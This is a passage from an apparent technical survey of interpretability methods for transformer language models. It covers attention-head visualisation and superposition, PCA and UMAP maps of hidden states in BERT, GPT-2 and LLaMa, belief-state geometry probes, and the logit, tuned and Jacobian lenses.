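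Other difficulties would remain even if the coordinates were fixed. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes a tool for studying attention heads and explains that heads are harder to visualise than neurons because a head is high rank, combines two circuits, and acts over a whole context.

A neuron is comparatively simple. It computes a single number from the dot product of a token's vector with a fixed list of weights, then adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Colouring each token by this number shows where in a text the neuron is active, which takes 1,000 colour values for a text of 1,000 tokens.

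The rank of a head is the number of independent directions that its computation uses. If a head had rank 1, its score would be a single product:

score between positions i and j = (xᵢ · a) × (xⱼ · b) / √d

Here a might measure how much a token resembles a verb, and b how much it resembles a noun. One chart of the tokens that score high on a and another of those that score high on b would then describe where the head attends. But a head in GPT-2 small sums as many as 64 such products. The coordinate freedom also lets one split the same total into 64 products in infinitely many ways, so there is no reason to expect any single product to be meaningful by itself.

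It is an open question how many directions a typical attention behaviour needs. Luger and colleagues suggest that most behaviours may need only two to six directions, which people could probably interpret. They suggest that others may need nearly all of a head's dimensions, and they doubt that sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already tried something similar. They passed a head's queries through one small network and its keys through another, so that each query feature interacted only with its paired key feature. The sum of these interactions was meant to reproduce the head's attention weights. They could not reproduce the weights accurately with a reasonably small number of active features, and about a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reproduction. They suspected that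 rank-1 features were the problem, but did not rule out a fault in the training.

Because each head has two circuits, two heads with identical attention weights can write different things. In one layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, several heads attended to recent tokens using the same pair of query and key parts. Their OV circuits appeared to read mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence was weak. A picture of the attention weights would have made these heads look more alike than they were.

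Drawing the circuits separately may not be enough either. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, networks that imitate an attention layer using many features, each with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. These networks jointly learned where information moves and what information moves. When the team instead chose the features without regard to movement, the results were much harder to interpret and in most settings no more accurate. The team concluded that where information moves and what information moves probably belong together.

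For a 1,000-token text, a head also has 500,500 weights to show, compared with a neuron's 1,000 activations. The two words that a large weight connects may not explain it, because a hidden state can contain information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly to the word "a" partly because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into that word's hidden state.

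### Several behaviours in one head

Polysemantic neurons often go together with superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do several unrelated things without any superposition.

If a neuron writes multiples of (0.6, 0.8) and activates at strength 2 for years and for line breaks, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the residual stream in both cases. Later layers therefore need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two.

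A head might write (2, 0) when it attends to part of a year and (0, 2) when it attends to a line break. A later layer could then read the first number for years and the second for line breaks, without using any other head's output. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 independent directions, so it has room for many unrelated behaviours.

Luger and colleagues go further and say that a polysemantic neuron is superposition by definition, since it depends on other neurons to make its meaning clear. This is true only if any sharing of features between neurons counts as superposition. By the stricter definition, which requires more features than dimensions, two polysemantic neurons can share two features without superposition. On either definition, a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to separate its meanings, while an attention head may be able to separate its own meanings by itself.

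Polysemantic heads seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of what counts as unrelated, but it suggests that a label such as "the head that links verbs to subjects" will often describe only how the head behaves on the texts someone happened to visualise.

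### Competition between keys

A query's attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one key leaves less for the others. A head can use this to carry out a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". It only has to give A a higher score than B. For example, A could score 8, B could score 4, and ten other tokens could score 0.

| Text contains | Score of B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
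| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| B only | 4 | – | 0.85 |

B's score is 4 in both texts because it depends only on B and the query. Any method that explains this score, for example by listing the features that contribute to it, gives the same explanation for both texts, so it cannot show why B receives 85% of the attention in one and 2% in the other. A drawing of all the weights at this position shows the difference, but discovering the rule requires comparing texts with and without A.

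Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one pair of tokens at a time and do not know how often heads rely on such priorities. If heads often do, lists of the token pairs that a head prefers will leave out an important part of what it does.

### Features spread over several heads

Drawing each head separately also assumes that a head is a meaningful unit. Many researchers suspect that it often isn't, and that some attention behaviours are in superposition across heads, as features can be across neurons.

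*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains how this could happen. Suppose that several later words all need to attend to "rain", and that doing so should lead to a different prediction at each of them. A head's OV circuit receives the vector at "rain" but no information about which later word is attending to it, so one head cannot write something different for each word. If there are more such cases than heads, the model may spread them over combinations of heads. Small models trained on artificial tasks of this type develop such combinations, but Luger and colleagues doubt that these models capture something that happens in real heads.

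Jermyn and colleagues reported what they called significant evidence from a real 18-layer language model. They trained some multi-token transcoders whose features could draw on several heads and others whose features were each limited to one. At the same accuracy, the single-head transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features. More of their features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

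*Progress on Attention* also found signs that features spread across layers. A single network trained to represent the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two networks trained on one layer each. The paper presents all this as preliminary work. The comparisons show that features spanning several heads give a shorter description of the model, but they do not identify a specific behaviour that the model computes in this way.

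*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) tries to undo the suspected superposition by replacing an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. It finds cleaner versions of known behaviours such as induction. This evidence is also indirect, because the replacement is a new network trained to give similar outputs. Each small head can write in only one direction, so the replacement divides a broad behaviour such as copying among many heads, as Luger and colleagues note.

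In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Heads that cooperate on a complex task do not qualify if each is understandable alone.

The closest candidate so far comes from a paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, dated a month earlier. In the second of their model's four layers, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no noticeable effect on that attention. The same part of the weights therefore produces this behaviour in several heads. The interaction that connects a verb like "is" to an earlier "it"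 is less widely spread, lying almost entirely in one head with a small share in another.

The experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues shows that a computation can extend over several heads in a language model trained on ordinary text. If a figure has one panel per head, such a computation is split across several panels and mixed with whatever else those heads do. The experiment does not settle the question of superposition. One of the heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so an ordinary drawing of that head would already reveal the behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the word "superposition", which they reserve for a layer whose computations outnumber the heads they are spread over.

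## Maps of hidden states across layers

Hidden states from all the layers of a transformer share one space, so a scatter plot can show them together, like the rows of a word-embedding table. Plotting hidden states involves more choices, including which texts, layers and tokens to use and whether to rescale or average the vectors first. Different choices can give very different pictures of the same model.

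### Word senses in BERT

One early approach was to keep the word fixed and vary the sentence. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool in which the user types a word and picks a layer. The tool collects 1,000 sentences containing that word from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, runs them through the 12-layer version of BERT, and plots the word's 1,000 hidden states at that layer using UMAP. A word-embedding table has only one vector for each word, so all 1,000 sentences would give the same point.

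The map for "die" shows three clearly separate clusters, one for each meaning. Position within the verb's cluster is also partly related to the number of people dying.

UMAP can make clusters look more separate than they are, so Coenen and colleagues also tested the hidden states without projecting them. They took sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word and averaged the hidden states for each sense. They then gave each word in a second set of sentences the sense whose average was nearest. This scored 71.1 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 100, while always choosing the most common sense scores 64.8. The score rose from layer to layer. The hidden states do separate word senses, then, but a gain of 6.3 points is less than the picture of "die" would lead one to expect. (Part of the reason is that the method falls back on the most common sense for any word missing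 from the labelled sentences.)

A second experiment joined pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses. For example, a sentence about a man who "went to London" might be joined by "and" to one about a man who "went prone on his stomach". In the final layer, the share of words that lay closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence instead did not move the words towards the wrong sense. A point's place on a word-sense map therefore depends partly on how the rest of the text uses the same word.

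### One direction, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the names people give to a map's axes can easily be wrong. People often choose a name by looking at the sentences at one end of an axis and treating what they have in common as the meaning of the direction.

They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the final hidden state at a marker that BERT places before the text. They then chose one of the 768 coordinates, which they call neurons, and read the ten sentences with the highest values. Neuron 221 gave a clear pattern in each source, but never the same one:

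| Source | Sentences with the highest values |
| --- | --- |
| Questions from Quora | Ask about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a pocket or case |

Anyone who had looked at only one source would have come away with a convincing label that fails on the others.

To find out how common this is, two researchers read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a direction or was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the coordinates. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

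Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the four sources occupying different regions of the space and to nearby sentences tending to resemble each other. In a two-dimensional example, the Quora questions might lie around (0, 5) and the sentences from novels around (0, −5). Along the direction (1, 0), the highest-scoring question might be at (2, 5) and the highest-scoring sentence from a novel at (2, −5). Both score 2, but they are 10 apart. The other high-scoring questions probably lie near the first one and resemble it for that reason, whether or not the direction has a meaning. The readers also introduced some error, since the one who found the most patterns found 1.6 per set and the one who found the fewest found 0.56.

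Some directions did keep a meaning across all four sources. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell as a neuron's value increased. Between 23% and 30% of all neuron–token pairs passed this test in any one source, and 1.9% passed it in all four. Chance alone would give 1.7% in a single source and almost none in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The same advice applies to the axes of a PCA plot, because they depend on the texts used to make it.

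### Six measurements in every layer

Both BERT studies drew one layer at a time. In a study for ICLR Blogposts from late 2025, Alex Ning, Vainateya Rangaraju and Yen-Ling Kuo mapped many layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa together. They recorded a vector at six points in each layer, for every token:

1. the rescaled input to the attention part;
2. the attention output;
3. the residual stream after the model adds that output;
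4. the rescaled input to the feed-forward part;
5. the feed-forward output;
6. the residual stream after the model adds that output.

The texts came from books written before 1919. GPT-2 read 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMa read 64 passages of 2,048. Each LLaMa vector had 4,096 numbers, which the researchers first reduced to 512 with PCA to save memory and time.

It isn't entirely clear which GPT-2 model the researchers used. The post names GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, but it numbers the layers from 0 to 11, which would match GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. GPT-2 small seems likelier, because the researchers used the layer numbers to select their data, while the name could be a slip. The difference matters because many of the results come from layers 2 to 8, which the post calls intermediate. Those layers are in the middle of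 GPT-2 small but would be near the start of GPT-2 Large. For the LLaMa model, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, the name and the numbering agree.

Three preparatory steps shape the plots, and the first removes differences in vector length. Hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, with a large jump in the last one, so a PCA plot of the raw vectors shows little except this growth. The researchers therefore divided each vector by its length, which keeps only its direction. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). After this step, the plots of both models show an orderly progression from the early layers to the late ones.

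The researchers computed the PCA directions from all the vectors but plotted only averages, because a plot of millions of points is unreadable. Averaging over passages leaves one point per position and layer, and brings out what depends on position. Averaging over positions leaves one point per passage and layer. Both methods make the groups look tidier than they are. For example, averaging over 64 passages cuts the random scatter to an eighth if the passages vary independently.

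They also did not subtract the average vector before PCA. This keeps the origin in place, but it can use up an axis on something that all the points share. For the two points (10, 1) and (10, −1), ordinary PCA puts its first axis along the second coordinate, where the points differ. Without the subtraction, the first axis runs along the first coordinate, where the points are identical.

### Attention outputs apart from feed-forward outputs

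Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo's main finding is that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupy separate regions of the plot in the intermediate layers of both models. These are the outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream. The separation appears in PCA plots with and without scaling to unit length, so it does not come only from a difference in vector length. It also appears in UMAP plots of individual vectors, so averaging did not create it. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had reported it.

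The meaning of the separation is less clear, because it could come from a constant offset in each part's outputs. Suppose every attention output were (5, 0) plus a little variation, and every feed-forward output were (0, 5) plus a little variation. The plot would show two distinct regions even if the variation, which carries everything specific to the text, looked the same in both. PCA without mean subtraction is especially sensitive to such offsets, and UMAP would respond to them too. Subtracting each part's own average output and redrawing the maps would test this explanation. If the regions then merged, the separation would reflect the offsets and reveal little about the information the two parts handle.

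### A very long vector at the first position

In both models, the hidden state of the first token in a text becomes far longer than the others after the first few layers, then shrinks again in the last ones.

A single vector like this can dominate a PCA plot. If the first of 1,024 vectors has length 100 and the rest have length 1, the first contributes 10,000 of the 11,023 total squared length, or 91%. The first principal component will then point almost exactly along that vector, and the other points will cluster tightly near the origin. ICLR Blogposts therefore left the first position out of most of its maps. Scaling the vectors to unit length also solves the problem, as does a version of UMAP that compares only directions.

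LLaMa's first token produces a very long vector mostly because of its position, rather than because of the special marker that began all of the model's training texts. The researchers tested this by giving the models every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, as the first and only token. The great majority of LLaMa's tokens produced a very long vector. This is a little surprising, since LLaMa has no position vector that could mark a token as the first. The researchers suppose that the model has learned some more complicated way to detect the first position. It might use the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Earlier work that they cite found that these long vectors act partly as a constant bias and are related to the large attention weights that many heads give to the first token.

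Other positions also leave visible traces. The researchers averaged the hidden states at each position over passages and layers, reduced the result to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, the positions form a regular, winding curve in every pair. Others had already found that GPT-2's position vectors form a kind of helix, and the hidden states still have this shape. In LLaMa, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and the pattern fades after the first few components. Rotary encoding could produce this tail, but so could the averaging in attention heads. A head at position 3 mixes at most three values, so each one matters, while a head at position 1,500 can mix so many that its output may hardly change from one position to the next. The researchers say they can't tell from their plots which explanation is right.

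### Outliers that come and go in UMAP

A reviewer asked for evidence that the UMAP plots were stable. The intermediate layers of LLaMa produced about 5.8 million attention and feed-forward outputs, too many to use at once, so the researchers fitted UMAP to a random sample of 100,000 and then placed a different sample of 500,000 on the resulting map.

Repeated UMAP runs on GPT-2 always gave much the same picture. The runs on LLaMa always separated attention from feed-forward outputs, but in some of them a few points landed far from the rest. Fitting these outliers into the plot squeezed all the other points into a smaller area. ICLR Blogposts shows six random runs, of which three have such outliers, and in one of these the main group has shrunk severely. When the researchers fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, extreme outliers appeared in nearly every run.

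More data would normally make a map more reliable. The researchers suggest that a few unusual vectors may upset the fit whenever the sample includes them. The numbers fit this explanation if there are only a few dozen such vectors. With 30 among the 5.8 million, a sample of 100,000 would miss all of them in about 59% of runs, and a sample of 500,000 in about 7%. With 300, the smaller sample would miss them all in only 0.5% of runs, so clean maps would be very rare, as the researchers also point out. They leave the cause open.

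Some of the outliers in one map were traced to the text that produced them. Two of the first 15 passages contained outliers. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, which was a feed-forward output at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in what looks like a recipe book. The other had 137, all from the attention part of one layer, at vertical bars and dashes of the kind used to draw tables in plain text. The same characters occurred elsewhere without producing outliers. None of the vectors had a length close to zero, which could have made its direction arbitrary.

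UMAP put the full stop and the bars in almost the same remote spot on the map, even though their vectors are unrelated. The bars were similar to each other, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9, but the similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, so those two are nearly at right angles in the original space. A full day of adjusting the settings did not completely remove the outliers. The separation between attention and feed-forward outputs is therefore a stable feature of these maps, but the position of an outlying point means very little.

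### Fitting a subspace before drawing

PCA and UMAP use only the vectors, so the viewer has to work out what the picture shows. Another approach is to choose a property that the vectors are expected to contain, search for the directions that hold it, and plot the vectors along only those directions. The directions span a subspace, a flat slice of the full space with fewer dimensions. Researchers usually call the fitted transformation into this subspace a probe.

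John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) found a linear transformation of BERT's hidden states after which the squared distance between two words' states is roughly the number of steps between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. In this tree, each word attaches to the word it depends on. In "black cats sleep", "black" attaches to "cats" and "cats" attaches to "sleep", so "black" is two steps from "sleep".

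Coenen and colleagues show why squaring the distances is natural. If "sleep" is at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "black" at (1, 1), the squared distances are 1 from "sleep" to "cats", 1 from "cats" to "black" and 2 from "sleep" to "black". These exactly match the number of steps between the words in the tree. This works for any tree if each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Ordinary distances cannot match the steps once one word has three others attached to it, because each of the three would have to be 1 from that word and 2 from each of the other two, which is impossible in any number of dimensions.

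An exact embedding of a 20-word parse tree needs 19 dimensions, so a drawing on paper distorts it. Coenen and colleagues drew the transformed hidden states with PCA and added lines between grammatically linked words. They coloured each line by its error in the full space, so the viewer does not have to rely on its length on the page. The errors were partly systematic. Each link should have a squared length of 1, but the average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

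A probe finds what the researcher asked for, which is an advantage over PCA but can also mislead. Its results therefore need to be compared with what the same procedure finds when there is nothing special to find. Coenen and colleagues made this comparison for word senses. They trained a transformation to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together and push different senses apart, then repeated the nearest-average test. As a control, they used a random transformation of the same size.

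| Dimensions kept | Trained transformation | Random transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 128 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.2% | 68.0% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The evidence for a special word-sense subspace is the gap between the table's middle column and the results for random projections, which is 1.6 points at 128 dimensions and 4.3 at 16. In the middle column, 128 dimensions do as well as 768, but 128 random dimensions do nearly as well, because random projections to that many dimensions keep distances roughly intact.

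In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same concern about a prize-winning paper on how language models arrange concepts in space. They report that random substitutes give similar results, which undermines that paper's conclusions.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated an entire shape and then looked for it in a small transformer, whereas most probes look for one property at a time. They could calculate the shape because they made the training data themselves, with hidden Markov processes.

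A hidden Markov process is a machine with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, both with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. One of the paper's examples repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit" and has three states:

- S₀ emits 0 and moves to S₁.
- S₁ emits 1 and moves to Sᵣ.
- Sᵣ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S₀.

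An observer who knows these rules still has to work out which state the machine is in. The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one per hidden state, given the tokens so far. With η for the current belief and x for the next token, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by this matrix discards the states that could not have emitted x and moves the remaining probability to the next states. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

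Suppose that the observer starts with 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. S₀ never emits 1, so its share drops out. S₁ always emits 1, so its 1/3 moves to Sᵣ. Sᵣ emits 1 half of the time, so 1/6 moves to S₀. These add up to 1/2, and dividing by that gives 2/3 for Sᵣ and 1/3 for S₀. Two more tokens remove all doubt:

| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | Sᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
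| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Plotting every belief the observer could reach shows the belief-state geometry of the process.

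In this example the geometry is just a few points. The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three states and the tokens A, B and C. Its tokens are less conclusive, so each one shifts the belief to a new point. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it, the next token makes copies of those copies, and so on, so the reachable points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. The model saw only the tokens. They then looked for the triangle in the following way:

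1. Run the model on all possible input sequences and record the final residual-stream vector at every position. Each vector a has 64 numbers.
2. Use the update rule to calculate the correct belief b for the same tokens.
3. Find the matrix W and the vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b on average, by ordinary linear regression.
4. Plot Wa + c for every input, with colours that show the correct belief.

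The plot closely resembled the predicted fractal, including its fine structure. The regression has 195 parameters (3 × 64 + 3), too few to fit each point individually, since there are 6,561 different eight-token sequences alone.

To check this result, the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data, and the other 80% still formed the fractal with a similar error. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the texts. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it cannot produce a fractal from arbitrary vectors. Earlier in training, the picture was blurred. It sharpened gradually as the regression error and the model's prediction error fell together.

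### A shape spread over several layers

Shai and colleagues got a different result with a second process, which emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. This process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next token. They could not find the predicted geometry in any single layer, including the final one. It appeared when they joined the vectors from all the layers end to end at each position and ran the regression on the combined vectors.

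The table for the simpler process suggests why the final layer may not preserve the differences between beliefs. The next token is 0 with probability 1/2 before any tokens, after "1, 0" and after "1, 0, 1", although the beliefs differ. The final hidden state is used only to predict the next token, so it can drop this difference. Predictions at later positions still depend on the difference, but their attention heads can retrieve it from earlier layers. Mess3 does not have this problem, because different beliefs give different next-token probabilities.

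To check that the long vectors contain more than next-token predictions, the researchers measured the distance between the points that the regression produced for every pair of beliefs. The distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measured distances, and the distances between the correct next-token predictions explained 31%.

An ordinary map that pooled every layer into one scatter plot would still have missed this structure, because it would show each layer's vector as a separate point. The regression could combine parts of the belief from different layers. Its longer input vector also gives it more freedom, so checks on held-out and shuffled data matter even more here than for Mess3, the process for which the paper describes those controls.

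Failing to find a shape by linear regression does not prove that a model lacks the information. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-digit process perfectly without holding the beliefs in a linear form. When regression does find the shape, a linear formula can recover the beliefs from the vectors, but the model might not use them. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether it does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) follows up by describing an algorithm by which attention could carry out a constrained form of the updating.

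The processes are also tiny, with at most five states and three tokens. For natural language, nobody can calculate the correct beliefs, and a list with one probability per state would be far longer than any hidden state, so a model would have to compress it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes one way it could do so. If a process consists of two interacting parts that start out uncorrelated, the joint belief remains a product of two separate beliefs, and a model can store both without losing information. For parts with 30 and 40 states, that takes 70 numbers instead of 1,200. Small transformers trained on such processes developed separate linear representations of the parts.

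### A curve that counts characters

The triangle of beliefs is flat, and a regression can find it because the beliefs are a linear function of the vector. Features can also be curved. Shai and colleagues mention an earlier finding that language models represent the days of the week roughly on a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a curve for a quantity that doesn't repeat, the number of characters so far in a line of text. A language model has to track this number to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, although it reads tokens of different lengths. The researchers averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states separately for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six dimensions held about 95% of the variance, and in those dimensions the averages lie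 in order of character count along a single winding curve.

If character counts were placed along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart or the vectors at the ends would be very long. A curve avoids this trade-off. Suppose that the counts up to 150 lie on half of a circle with radius 1, at 1.2 degrees per character. Two counts that differ by 10 are then only 0.21 apart. A second circle in two more dimensions, on which the counts advance five times as fast, increases that distance to 1.02, while the length of each vector grows only from 1 to 1.41. Counts that differ by 60 coincide on the fast circle, but the slow one keeps them 1.18 apart.

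The winding shape alone is weak evidence that the model has learned this solution. If the similarity between two averaged hidden states depends only on the difference between their counts and falls off smoothly, PCA will produce wave-like components whatever the reason for the similarity. Averaging also hides how closely individual hidden states follow the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the part of a hidden state that lies in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different character count, and the model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly. This test is stronger than using held-out data or shuffled labels because it shows that the model uses the count stored in that subspace. An attention head then compares the count with the line width, a relation between two positions that the curve cannot show.

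## Translating hidden vectors into words

A map of hidden states has no labels. People name its regions and axes using the texts that produced the points, or a property they already had in mind, such as the number of characters in a line. The model's vocabulary provides ready-made labels, because the unembedding matrix has a vector for every token. Several methods use this matrix, sometimes with a correction, to translate vectors from the middle of the model into tokens.

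### The logit lens

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. It skips the remaining layers and unembeds a hidden state h straight away:

logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before it.

The usual drawing is a grid with one column per text position and one row per layer. Each cell contains the token with the highest probability. nostalgebraist drew such a grid for the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the words "GPT-3, an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters" from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The input tokens are below the columns and the correct next tokens are above them. Colour shows the logit of the token in the cell, and an outline marks cells that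 agree with the model's final prediction.

In the column for "aut", the first piece of "autoregressive", some of the earlier cells contain "oreceptor", which would form "autoreceptor", a real word from biology. Later cells contain the correct "oregressive". In the column for "175", the early cells contain "million", and the final prediction is a comma instead of the correct "billion". In the column for "an", the earlier cells include "enormous" and "massive", though "massive" doesn't fit grammatically after "an". The lowest layers sometimes give nonsense, higher layers give words of roughly the right kind, and the final prediction often appears well before the last layer.

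Each cell shows only the top-ranked of 50,257 tokens, which can hide other tokens that rank nearly as high. nostalgebraist also tried a text that uses the word "plasma" twice, the second time in a repeated phrase. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top only in the last few layers, as though information about it had been lost and then recovered. A second plot showed the input token's rank at each layer. At the first "plasma", the word stayed strikingly high in the ranking without being at the top.

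### Correcting for a change of coordinates

The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same directions for words as the last layer. The residual stream makes this likely, because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, but doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions, which would make the lens useless.

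Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and two-dimensional hidden states, and its later layers always rotate the vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. The hidden state (0, 2) then becomes (−2, 0).

| Word | Its vector | Score before the turn | Score after the turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| milk | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| bread | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| rain | (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The model predicts "rain", but the logit lens gives "bread" at the earlier layer.

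This problem occurs in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo grid, nothing before layer 21 made sense. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, adds a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

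The researchers leave the model unchanged and train A and b so that the result is close to the model's final prediction. In the example, A would be the quarter turn and b would be zero. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and more reliably than the logit lens.

The training target is also a weakness, because a lens can score well by anticipating the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The logit lens did show "Mars", but before 58% of the depth it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

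In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its learned bias, b. Because b is the same for every text, the better predictions in those layers are not evidence that the hidden state already contains the answer.

### Token pairs in a head's weights

The translation into words also works on an attention head's weights, with no text at all. The QK circuit W_QK turns two hidden states into an attention score. With E for the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, the product

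E W_QK Eᵀ

is a table with one row and one column per token. The entry for "capybara" and "brown" is the unscaled score that a query at "capybara" would give a key at "brown" if both hidden states were plain embeddings. The matching table for the OV circuit shows which words become likelier when the head attends to a given word. A head that copies words has large numbers on the diagonal of that table.

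Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this idea to every layer, mostly using GPT-2 medium. Any hidden state x can be rewritten as a list of vocabulary scores, x̂ = xEᵀ. If a matrix E′ undoes this step, the attention score between x and y is

x W_QK yᵀ = x̂ (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) ŷᵀ

The score is therefore exactly a weighted sum over pairs of words, but the table shown to readers is an approximation. Readers can look only at the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and the top entries obtained with an exact inverse represent the whole vector badly. Dar and colleagues therefore use E in place of E′. They also ignore biases and the rescaling of vectors.

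Choosing which entries to read causes a further problem. For one head in GPT-2 small, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, all derived from 98,304 weights, and listing the largest ones can mislead. Here are two rows of an invented table:

| Query | Key "brown" | Key "old" | Key "capybara" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capybara | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| the | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The three largest entries are all in the row for "the", but a query at "the" would divide its attention equally among these keys. The head's selective attention appears in the other row, so entries should be compared within a row. Even this does not guarantee a readable result, because McCormick's puzzling list for "happy", which began with "make" and "making", corresponds to the top of one such row.

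A table of token pairs can reveal matches that no sample text happens to contain, but not how often a head uses them. After the first layer, the hidden state at "brown" contains much more than the embedding of "brown". With rotary encoding, the table also changes with the distance between the two tokens.

Dar and colleagues tested the approach by using the vocabulary to compare models. They translated the weights of two BERT models with different random starting points into vocabulary scores, and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. They also transferred a classifier trained on film reviews into a model that had never learned the task. The transferred classifier reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Vocabulary coordinates therefore have at least partly similar meanings in different models, but these tests do not confirm any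 particular pair of words.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues corrected the logit lens without training it to predict the output. They measured how changes in a hidden state affect the end of the computation:

1. Run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
2. At each position, calculate how a tiny change in the hidden state would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. This gives a matrix of rates, called a Jacobian. If raising the first number of the hidden state by 0.01 raises the second number of the final vector by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3.
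3. Average the matrices over positions and texts to get one matrix J for the layer.
4. Translate any hidden state h with softmax(W_U · norm(Jh)).

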